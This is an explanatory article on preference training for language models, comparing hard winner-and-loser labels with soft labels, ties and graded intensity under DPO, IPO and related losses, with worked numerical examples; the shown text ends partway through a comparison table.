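# What is lost when preference training reduces each comparison to a winner and a loser

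## How graded judgements become winners and losers

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between responses. This stage follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Developers use comparisons because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one themselves.

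Ten people may read the same two answers and split six to four, and one of the six may think the difference trivial. Most training methods record only which answer won. Researchers disagree about whether the discarded detail matters.

### From a comparison to a training step

A training example starts with a prompt, such as a question about a headache. A model writes two responses. A judge, such as a paid annotator or another language model, compares them, and the developer stores the verdict as a label. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the winning response more probable relative to the losing one. Recent pipelines do this for 100,000 to 300,000 pairs.

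A hard label records only which response won. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the pair's choice probability, which is the share of judges, or of repeated judgements, that would pick the first response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes obtaining a soft label either by polling several raters and taking the share of votes, or by computing a probability from an AI judge's scores. Rounding at one half turns a soft label into a hard one, and nobody can recover the original number from a single pair's hard label.

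To learn from labels, an algorithm needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a reward, a number for how good the response is as an answer to its prompt, and takes the choice probability to be the logistic function σ of the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

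Equal rewards give each response a choice probability of 0.5. A difference of about 0.4 gives the response with the higher reward a probability of 0.6, and a difference of about 2.2 gives it 0.9. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. The model has only two outcomes, so it assigns no probability to a tie, though statisticians have extended it to allow ties.

The older way to use this model has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels, then use reinforcement learning to find a language model that maximises

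average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is the language model before preference training. The divergence is a standard measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and beta (β) sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Without that penalty, the language model could drift towards text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

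Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a few lines of algebra. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) for the reference model's probability. The trained model that maximises the quantity above has the form

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

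Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, and it is far too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the two models:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels, and what remains is the reward margin m between the winner y₁ and the loser y₂:

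m = β log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) )

DPO puts m in place of the reward difference and trains the model to make the recorded labels probable. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(m)

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are the same, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2.2 the loss is about 0.11, and it keeps falling more and more slowly as the margin grows. The pair's effect on the model's updates also shrinks, in proportion to σ(−m).

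Beta determines how far the model must move to reach a given margin. For a margin of 2.2, the odds of the winner against the loser must be 81 times the reference model's odds if beta is 0.5, and about 3.5 billion times if beta is 0.1. These factors are less extreme than they sound, because the probability of a response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities. The judges' only input to the formula is which response counts as y₁.

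### What a hard label leaves out

Reducing a comparison to a winner and a loser can discard three kinds of information. The first is the choice probability, which is how often judges pick one response over the other. The second is intensity, which is how much better that response is. Papers use "preference strength" for both, but the two can easily differ, since nearly all judges may prefer the same response while finding the difference trivial. The third is the tie, a judge's verdict that two responses are equally good. A choice probability of one half does not imply a tie, because half the judges may prefer each response.

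Four invented pairs show the differences. Ten judges vote on each, and the response with more votes stands first.

| Pair | Votes | Choice probability | Flaw in the losing response | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9–1 | 0.9 | a typo | first response wins |
| B | 6–4 | 0.6 | none specified | first response wins |
| C | 5–5 | 0.5 | no loser | none |
| D | 9–1 | 0.9 | dangerous medical advice | first response wins |

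Under majority labels, A, B and D become the same record. At equal margins, DPO pushes the model equally hard on all three. Pair C has no majority, so the developer must delete it or pick a winner by coin toss, which makes it look just like A too. Soft labels would separate A, B and C, but not A from D, because 0.9 is the right choice probability for both. Only a measure of intensity could distinguish a typo from advice that might injure someone. To learn whether C is a tie, the developer would have had to let the judges mark ties.

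The same thing happens with longer lists. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares three responses that score 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 with three that score 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A method that uses only the order treats the two lists identically, although the gap between best and worst is 0.98 in one and 0.02 in the other. The ranking is ordinal data, meaning it gives only the order. The scores would be cardinal data if equal gaps meant equal differences in quality, which is a further assumption. In the *LiPO* experiments, each score is a response's average probability of winning against the others in its list, so a wide gap means a reliable win but not necessarily a large improvement.

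### Where the detail disappears

Some of an annotator's judgement is never recorded, because the rating form has no option for it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes over 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 annotators. For each comparison, annotators chose one of six grades, from "much better" to "slightly better" for either response, or declared neither response valid. The scale has no midpoint, so an annotator who found two valid responses equally good had to favour one.

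NVIDIA gathered three to five annotations per pair and kept the three that agreed most. If those three were more than two points apart, it dropped the pair. Otherwise it rounded their average to a whole number. Some averages round to zero, which the dataset records as equality, and Wang and colleagues leave those pairs out of reward-model training. The scale has no midpoint, so none of the annotators marked these pairs as ties. Because the three grades are within two points of each other, their average rounds to zero only when two annotators marked one response slightly better and the third marked the other slightly better.

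The released dataset still contains the graded averages, but this remaining detail can be lost later, when someone else trains on the data. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of the company's training tools, lists HelpSteer3 among its ready-made datasets. The guide uses the standard DPO loss, which takes a chosen and a rejected response but no grade.

A simple majority vote goes further and conflicts with the derivation of DPO, in which Rafailov and colleagues assume that the recorded winners are sampled according to the choice probability. Under that assumption, a response that one judge in ten prefers should win about a tenth of its recorded comparisons, but after a majority vote it wins none.

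In many pipelines, a judge scores each response separately instead of comparing two, and the developer keeps only which one scored higher. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA made the response with the higher helpfulness rating the winner and dropped pairs with identical ratings, which left 7,221 pairs. For Qwen2, released the same year, Alibaba used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several sampled responses.

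Reports from 2026 describe a similar procedure. For the Japanese model family LLM-jp-4, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10 (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). The top scorer became the winner and the bottom scorer the loser, provided that the winner scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points. Scores of 7 and 5 thus produce the same label as scores of 10 and 1, while a pair with scores of 6 and 1 is excluded. For safety prompts, the scale ran from 1 to 5 and a lead of one point was enough. This produced about 150,000 pairs for each of two models, which were trained with a beta of 0.5. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also describes turning a reward model's scores into pairs for writing tasks. Index SLM was trained with a beta of 0.1 on more than 100,000 pairs in all, some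 of them built by hand.

When scores are equal, another rule has to decide which response wins or loses. If several LLM-jp-4 responses shared the top score, the winner was chosen at random with a fixed seed, as were up to two losers from the responses that shared the bottom score. This is milder than tossing a coin over pair C, since the winner and the loser still differ in score, but it discards the fact that another response was just as good as the winner. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset scored by GPT-4, has a more serious problem. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that GPT-4 frequently gave the chosen and rejected responses identical scores, so the scores cannot have decided the winner in those pairs. A separately trained reward model agreed with the order of about 75% of the pairs. Thinking Machines' guide also offers UltraFeedback, in a "binarized" version.

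Other developers discard close comparisons. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta asked annotators to grade each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, then trained on the upper two grades and discarded pairs of similar responses. Among the pairs it kept, "significantly better" and "better" became the same label. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish model, describes using a reward model to select pairs with a suitable distance between winner and loser. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and removes pairs with equal scores.

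There is a practical reason to delete near-ties. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 translations of each source sentence. They paired the best with the worst to form a clear pair, and the two closest in quality to form a near-tie, which was still given a winner and a loser. Adding the near-ties to ordinary DPO training made the translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. This result supports deleting near-ties when the method must treat every pair as a win, but it doesn't show whether a method that represents near-ties better could use them.

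Some recent pipelines use pairs of responses that nobody graded. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO stage of Olmo 3, an open model, has 250,000 single-turn pairs. In half of them, the winner is a response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the loser is one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT model judged the other half. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a related dataset in which the stronger model's response always wins. This is meant to work because the gap in quality drives the training, whatever the absolute quality of either response. The label discards no judgement, because none was made, but it also doesn't show whether the small model did nearly as well or failed completely. The loss for this stage, given in *Olmo 3* (2025), is a version of DPO that divides each log ratio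 by the length of the response, so its beta of 5 is not comparable with the values of 0.1 and 0.5 above.

Mistral's Ministral 3 is an exception among the recent models. During its preference training, the model writes two responses to a prompt, and a second model estimates the probability that each is better. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a loss that replaces the hard label by counting the pair in both directions, weighted by those probabilities. Mistral also adjusts the second model to make its probabilities better calibrated. A response that falls into an endless loop still loses automatically. The probabilities are the second model's estimates, not a count of human votes, so how much they reveal about real judges depends on that model. On the example pairs, an accurate estimator would separate A from B but still give A and D the same 0.9.

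Some researchers hold that hard labels suffice, because a large enough collection of them still shows how often each kind of response wins. Others would keep each pair's choice probability, so that a 6–4 vote and a 9–1 vote train the model differently. Some would let judges call two responses equally good, and would train the model on those ties. Others would have judges state, or otherwise reveal, how much better the winner is.

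## The case that winner-and-loser labels are enough

Many hard labels together can show how judges divide, even though a single label shows almost nothing. If judges prefer the concise answer 60% of the time, concise answers will win about 600 of 1,000 comparisons. On this view, the dataset still contains the choice probability, spread over many records, and ordinary training recovers it.

### Why a randomly drawn label is unbiased

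Take one pair and keep its two responses in a fixed order, whichever wins. Let p be the true choice probability for the first response, and let q = σ(m) be the probability that the model currently implies through its reward margin m. A developer who knew p could train on it directly by counting the pair in both directions:

loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The slope of this loss with respect to m is −(p − q), so each training step changes the margin in proportion to p − q. The margin rises while q is below p, falls while q is above p, and settles where q = p. The target margin is therefore log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.41 when p is 0.6.

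Now suppose the developer has only one verdict, from a judge picked at random. With probability p the first response wins, and the DPO loss pushes the margin up by 1 − q. With probability 1 − p the second response wins, and the loss pushes the margin down by q. The average push is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

This is the same push that the soft label gives. The rest of the gradient depends on the model and the two responses, not on which one won, so the equality holds for every parameter. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* lists the scaling factor as 1 − q for ordinary DPO and p − q for a soft-label version, and concludes that ordinary DPO keeps pushing until q reaches 1. That is true if the same response wins every time, but when judges disagree, the downward pushes stop q at p.

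Drawing each label at random adds noise. The two possible pushes differ by 1, so the variance per label is p(1 − p), or 0.24 when p is 0.6. At the start of training, when q is 0.5, the average push is only 0.1, while the typical error per label is 0.49. Averaging over 2,400 labels cuts that error to 0.01. If this argument is right, the advantage of soft labels is that training needs fewer of them.

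The result does not depend on DPO or on the Bradley-Terry model. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train a language model to judge pairs of responses by stating the probability that one is better. Its reward is 1 − (stated probability − label)², where the label is a single verdict of 0 or 1. They prove that the model earns the highest expected reward by stating the true choice probability, provided that it is flexible enough to give the right number for each pair.

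Some evidence suggests that reward models behave this way in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest stated preference and treated the rest as binary and equally important. The researchers checked how often the higher-scoring response won in held-out comparisons. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the win rates closely followed the logistic curve. For a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, the higher-scoring response won slightly more often than the curve predicted. However, this check groups pairs by their reward margin, so a group with a 75% win rate could contain some pairs at 95% and others at 55%.

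### Why a majority label is biased

The proof requires each response to win in proportion to its choice probability, and a majority vote breaks that condition. Suppose 11 judges vote on a pair and each has a 60% chance of picking the first response. At least six of them will pick it about 75% of the time. A model that learns from majority labels therefore settles at 0.75, and its target margin rises from 0.41 to about 1.12. Adding judges makes the distortion worse, without limit:

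| Judges voting | Majority picks a 60% favourite | Target margin | Majority picks a 90% favourite | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 | 97% | 3.5 |
| 11 | 75% | 1.12 | 99.97% | 8.1 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.8 | almost always | 55 |

When a developer uses more judges, the label identifies the favourite response more reliably but gives less information about how strong a favourite it is.

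*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses the same problem for a simple model in which each verdict depends on a weighted sum of features. Fitting every individual label recovers the relative weights and their overall scale. Fitting majority labels recovers the relative weights but inflates the scale roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of judges. The relative weights determine which response ranks higher, so a model fitted to majority labels ranks responses correctly but with too much confidence.

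If majority voting inflated every margin by the same factor, a developer could compensate by multiplying beta by that factor, because DPO divides the margin by beta to decide how far the model should move. This works only roughly because the factor varies with the size of the majority. In the table, with 11 judges, the target margin grows 2.8 times for the 60% favourite and 3.7 times for the 90% favourite.

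Experiments with language models fit this account. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on two datasets, using either majority labels or every annotator's label. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the majority-trained model gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79, against 0.67 for the model trained on all labels. On HelpSteer2 the gap was smaller, 0.75 against 0.72. Accuracy barely changed, at 66.3% against 64.8% on MultiPref and 68.3% against 67.8% on HelpSteer2.

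Cheng and colleagues show that learning from majority votes is more robust than learning from individual labels when the assumed model of the judges is wrong, for example because some judges are much more erratic than others. In that case, as more judges label each pair, the ranking learned from individual labels eventually stops improving, while the ranking learned from majority labels keeps improving slowly. A developer who only needs to know which response is better may reasonably prefer the majority label.

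The harm depends on how the developer made the hard label. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, criticise standard reward modelling for collapsing split votes into a single majority label. That criticism does not apply to a dataset that records one randomly chosen judge per pair, but it does apply to many pipelines with AI judges. Always choosing the response with the higher reward-model score is like taking a majority vote of unlimited size, since 7.0 beats 6.9 every time. Alibaba selected the best and worst responses for Qwen2 this way. A developer could remove the bias by converting the scores into a probability and drawing the winner at random according to it, but anyone who trusts that probability might as well use it as a soft label.

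### How one judgement per pair can suffice

Few datasets have hundreds of judgements on the same pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes drawing one of four available annotations at random for each pair, to simulate typical data collection. If each pair has only one label, its choice probability has to be estimated from other pairs.

A model can do this because it computes every reward with the same parameters, so a label on one pair also shifts the margins of similar pairs. If 1,000 judges each compare a concise answer with a detailed one, each for a different prompt, and 60% prefer the concise answer, the upward and downward pushes balance when the margin for this kind of pair reaches 0.41. The standard error of the win rate is about 1.5 percentage points, the same as if 1,000 judges had voted on a single pair.

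Pooling of this kind can fail if, for example, the judges don't represent the people whose preferences matter. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the usual reading of the labels assumes an annotator drawn at random from the population. But early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, so the win rates mostly reflected their tastes.

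The model may also memorise individual labels. The proof covers a label that the model has not yet trained on, but after several passes over the same data, a large model can learn to treat a 60% favourite that happened to lose as a clear loser. Anthropic typically trained its reward models for a single pass. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta did the same after finding that longer training could cause over-fitting. People who want soft labels worry mainly about what happens when a model fits each pair exactly.

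Pooling can also be too coarse. If a model cannot distinguish pairs on which judges disagree from pairs on which they agree, it learns one blended probability for both. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an extreme example in which a model cannot tell three prompts apart and must answer all of them with the same strategy. Strategy A is best on two prompts and worst on the third, while strategy C is second-best on all three. However many comparisons are collected, they favour A, even if C is more useful overall because it nearly matches A on two prompts and does far better on the third.

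Zhang and colleagues found signs of blending in trained reward models. They tested whether a small reward margin identifies the pairs on which annotators strongly disagree. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, the Bradley-Terry models trained on every annotator's label scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. This result seriously weakens the claim that win rates preserve disagreement, but it weakens the case for simply switching to soft labels just as much. The summed loss for ten individual verdicts equals ten times the loss for a soft label set to their average, so both kinds of label train the same model.

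### Many pairs or many judges

A developer who can afford 50,000 judgements could collect one on each of 50,000 pairs, or ten on each of 5,000. Another judgement on the same pair costs about as much as one on a new pair, since someone has to read both responses either way.

The results of Cheng and colleagues support spreading a fixed number of judgements over more pairs. When their model describes the judges correctly and training uses every label, the error depends only on the total number of judgements, so spreading them out makes no difference. When the model is wrong, or when the developer reduces each pair's votes to a majority label, their formulas favour collecting one judgement per pair. These results describe large samples and a simple linear model, so they are only a guide to how a language model would behave.

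Li and colleagues tested almost exactly this choice. They trained AI judges on either 50,000 pairs with one label each or 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, then measured how well the judges predicted vote shares on 1,000 new pairs. With the squared reward described above, the judges trained on single labels were more accurate. The single-label judge based on Gemma-2-9B had a mean squared error of 0.076, against 0.097 for the better of two versions trained on averaged labels. For the judges based on Qwen-2.5-7B, the errors were 0.089 and 0.103. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the greater variety of prompts in the single-label data.

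The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the single-label judges learned by reinforcement learning and the others by imitating example answers. With a logarithmic reward, which is closer to the DPO loss, single labels gave slightly better results on Gemma and worse results on Qwen. All the votes came from one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using randomly chosen personas. Even in the best result, the judges' estimates of choice probabilities were typically off by about 28 percentage points.

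Large developers have also favoured variety. Meta chose binary comparisons for Llama 2 mainly to maximise the diversity of its prompts. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, and reward-model accuracy was still improving at that size. Anthropic hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a return comparable to that of a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues instead had several annotators judge each pair. Repeated judgements let a developer see which pairs are contested. With only one judgement per pair, the developer can't tell a minority opinion from a careless click.

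More labels do not always help, because averaging removes random variation but not systematic errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a small reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which was far larger. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) describes an experiment on five question-answering tasks, with weak labels priced at $0.10 and high-quality labels at $1. Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above $1,024. Those questions had correct answers, so the results are better evidence about mistakes than about differences in taste.

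### Why developers ask for a choice

The practical case for comparisons predates language-model training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by asking people to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and 900 of them, made in less than an hour, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores.

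They also compared the two kinds of data using a program that knew the true reward, which removed human error. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

Comparisons also don't need a shared scale. One judge's 8 may be another's 6, and a judge may grow stricter over an afternoon, but neither difference matters if each judge only has to say which of two responses is better. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that, in experiments on a variety of tasks, individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons, and that comparisons gave better estimates when their noise was low enough. Comparisons can do better even though scores can be turned into an order, and so should contain at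 least as much information, because people make different errors when they score. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) adds that people can often compare faster than they can score, so the same money pays for more judgements. A theorem also shows that binary data can rank items better than graded data under some conditions. Zhao and colleagues, who argue that comparisons impose severe limits on training, still grant that they are cheap, easy to scale and sensitive to subtle improvements.

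These are good reasons to prefer comparisons to absolute scores, but weaker reasons to record only the winner. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, and stored that answer as a soft label of one half. Speed also matters less when responses are long. Annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, and presumably spent much of that time reading, so an extra click for "slightly better" would add little time. Meta's annotators gave such a grade for every Llama 2 comparison, and Anthropic's crowdworkers had the option to give one.

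## The case for keeping the probability of each choice

When a large language model fits each pair separately, the pair's own label determines its margin. The case for soft labels starts with what DPO would do in that situation if training ran to the end.

### How far an ideal model moves

If judges pick the first response with probability p, the target margin is log(p / (1 − p)). In DPO, the margin is also beta times the change in the log of the two responses' probability ratio since the start of training. Setting the two equal, dividing by beta and exponentiating gives the ideal model π*:

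π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove this for DPO and for the older method with a separate reward model. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that p is the true share of raters. The ideal model takes the reference model's ratio and multiplies it by a factor that depends only on p and beta. For the example pairs, the factors are:

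| Pair | p | Target margin | Factor at beta 0.5 | Factor at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D (9–1) | 0.9 | 2.20 | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| B (6–4) | 0.6 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 58 |
| C (5–5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any pair with a hard label | 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If the winner were 200 tokens long and the loser's probability stayed fixed, a factor of 58 would make each of the winner's tokens only about 2% more probable on average.

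The ideal model sometimes leaves the loser more probable than the winner. Suppose the reference model writes the losing response three times as often as the winning one, and beta is 0.5. If judges vote 9–1 for the winner, the ideal model writes the winner 27 times as often as the loser. If they vote 6–4, it still writes the loser more often, by 4 to 3, because the judges' narrow preference isn't enough to offset the reference model's 3-to-1 ratio.

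For an even split, the factor is 1, so the reference model's ratio doesn't change. Chen, Yang and colleagues use this to explain why adding near-ties to DPO training had the side effect of keeping the trained models closer to the reference model. The effect was strong in translation, where half the pairs were near-ties, and weaker in summarisation, where about 15% were.

### Why a hard label has an infinite target

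Taken literally, a hard label means p is 1, so p / (1 − p) has no finite value. The loss −log σ(m) keeps falling however large the margin m grows, and the loser's ideal probability is zero. Raising beta doesn't help, because an infinite margin divided by any beta is still infinite.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows why the penalty for diverging from the reference model fails here. Suppose a reference model writes two responses equally often, and judges always prefer the first. A model that always writes the first response diverges from the reference model by log 2, or about 0.69, and the penalty is beta times that. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that never loses must have an infinitely higher reward than the other. No finite penalty can offset that, so the ideal model always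 writes the first response, whatever the value of beta.

Judges rarely agree so completely, but in small samples they often appear to. In an example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the true choice probability is 0.8 and the few labels available all favour the same response. At that probability, ten judges all choose the same response about 11% of the time and three judges do so 52% of the time, while a single judge's label is always unanimous. One time in five, a single judge will pick the less popular response, which makes the target infinite in the wrong direction. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against confusing one rater's verdict with a unanimous preference, because a single verdict is a reason to collect more samples and only a unanimous preference justifies an infinite ratio.

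This doesn't contradict the proof that randomly drawn labels are unbiased. When the concise answer wins 600 of 1,000 similar pairs, a model that must fit one margin to all of them still learns a margin of 0.41. A model that can fit a separate margin to each pair pushes 600 of them toward plus infinity and 400 toward minus infinity. Real models fall between these two cases, and the dispute is largely about how close they are to each.

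Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrated the second extreme with a model that chooses among three responses, trained on one comparison for each pair. Response a beat b and c, and b beat c. After 18,000 updates, the DPO model always chose a, at every beta they tried. They also note that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. In a typical preference dataset, most responses appear in only one pair, so most losers have never won. But the model in the experiment had only three adjustable numbers and no prompts, so the result shows the effect of the loss in isolation, not how a language model behaves after ordinary training.

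### What limits the margin in practice

The push on a pair shrinks as its margin grows, so the margin's growth slows sharply. If the margin moves in proportion to the push, each further unit eventually takes nearly three times as many updates as the one before. Developers usually stop training long before the margin becomes extreme. Limited capacity also restrains the margins, because a model that cannot fit every label separately can only fit a compromise between the labels of similar pairs.

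The older two-stage method has another safeguard. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that its reward models underfit hard labels in practice, so the rewards stay finite and the penalty remains effective. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this safeguard.

Measurements suggest that trained language models fall far short of the ideal. Chen, Malladi and colleagues checked how often preference-trained models gave the winning response a higher probability than the losing one. Most models did so less than 60% of the time on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, scored 54% on one dataset after an adjustment for response length, whereas the formula for the ideal model gave 98% at the median of the beta values they considered. DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ordering of two responses. This test is stricter than checking whether the reward margin is positive, since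 training can raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's and still leave the loser more probable. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO, as developers normally run it, abandons the reference model.

Early stopping keeps the margin finite, but the number of updates and the learning rate then determine its size. With majority labels, both are the same for a 6–4 vote as for a 9–1 vote. A developer who wants the two pairs to have different margins has to make the loss reflect the difference in votes.

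### Finite targets

Conservative DPO uses the two-sided loss from the previous section, which counts each pair in both directions. The simplest version uses the same p for every winner. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) writes this p as 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant. With ε at 0.1, every pair has a target margin of 2.2. This removes the infinite target but does not record how the judges voted. Using each pair's own soft label restores that information.

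When a pair is evenly split (p is 0.5), the conservative DPO loss holds the ratio of the two responses' likelihoods at the reference model's value. If the reference model wrote one response ten times as often as the other, that response would still be ten times as likely. The pair affects training only after other training has moved the ratio. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* argues that the two responses are equally good and need no update, and criticises the loss for forcing their likelihoods into balance, but the loss does this only if the reference model already gives them equal likelihoods.

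Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues change the objective. DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, so raising a response's win rate from 98% to 99% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the win rate, so a gain of one percentage point counts the same at any win rate. Because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, the possible gain is finite and the penalty for departing from the reference model always matters.

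For a pair with a hard label, the IPO loss is proportional to

(m − ½)²

The target margin is therefore 0.5 at every beta. With two responses and judges who always prefer the first, the IPO model writes the first response 99.3% of the time at a beta of 0.1, 73% at 0.5 and 52% at 5, so beta again controls how far the model moves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) draws the same contrast between IPO, whose squared loss discourages large departures from the reference model's ratios, and DPO, where the model that minimises the loss on a finite dataset can depart from them without limit.

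The notation for IPO varies between papers. The original paper defines the quantity inside the square as the change in the log ratio, without β, and gives it a target of 1/(2β). Multiplying both by β gives the target of ½ used above. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* includes β in that quantity but still prints the target as 1/(2β), which would be a different loss if read literally.

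IPO with hard labels still treats a narrow win and a clear one alike. Asadi and colleagues show that it is equivalent to giving every winner a soft label of 0.62 and using a squared loss. They conclude that IPO preserves the reference penalty because of this implied soft label, and that conservative DPO also preserves it without the squared loss. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that a uniform target strengthens the training signal for pairs whose true margin is below 0.5 and weakens it for pairs above. The target of 0.5 is slightly too high for a 6–4 vote, which has a true margin of 0.41, and less than a quarter of the true margin of 2.2 for a 9–1 vote.

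Soft labels let IPO separate the two. If judges pick the first response with probability p, a fraction p of the labels have a target of +½ and the rest have −½. A squared loss is lowest at the average, so the target becomes (2p − 1)/2. Randomly drawn hard labels give the same average when the model pools many similar pairs, as they do for DPO.

| Target margin under each loss | 9–1 vote | 6–4 vote | 5–5 vote |
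|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, majority label | infinite | infinite | no label |
| Conservative DPO, 0.9 for every winner | 2.20 | 2.20 | no label |
| Conservative DPO, soft label | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0 |
| IPO, majority label | 0.5 | 0.5 | no label |
| IPO, soft label | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

None of these targets fixes the probability of either response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism of IPO, which limits the ratio between two responses but not how far each one drifts from the reference model. It applies to any loss that depends only on the margin. Asadi and colleagues consider a reference model that gives the winner a probability of 0.02 and the loser 0.01. With a beta of 1 and a soft label of 10/11, the winner should become 20 times as probable as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005,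 which make both responses far less likely than before. Asadi and colleagues' method adds a constraint that makes the winner's probability rise and the loser's fall.

### Using the probability as a weight

Geometric DPO, the method that *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* introduces, uses p in another way. It replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(y₁)^p × π(y₂)^(1−p), and the loser's with the same average with the weights swapped. It does this for the trained model and the reference model alike, and treats the constants that would make the averages add up to one as fixed. After taking logarithms, the only change to the DPO loss is a factor in front of the margin:

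loss = −log σ((2p − 1) m)

The factor is 1 for a hard label, 0.8 for a 9–1 vote, 0.2 for a 6–4 vote and 0 for an even split, so near-ties have little influence and even splits have none.

When p is above 0.5, the slope of this loss is −(2p − 1) σ(−(2p − 1) m), which is negative at every margin m, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. A 6–4 vote therefore pushes the margin toward infinity, just as a hard label does. The soft label acts as a weight that changes only how fast the margin grows.

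The difference from conservative DPO appears only as training proceeds. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes on a pair at three margins, and a negative number means the loss pushes the margin down.

| Margin | DPO, hard label | Conservative DPO, 9–1 | Conservative DPO, 6–4 | Geometric DPO, 9–1 | Geometric DPO, 6–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
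| 5 | 0.007 | −0.09 | −0.39 | 0.014 | 0.054 |

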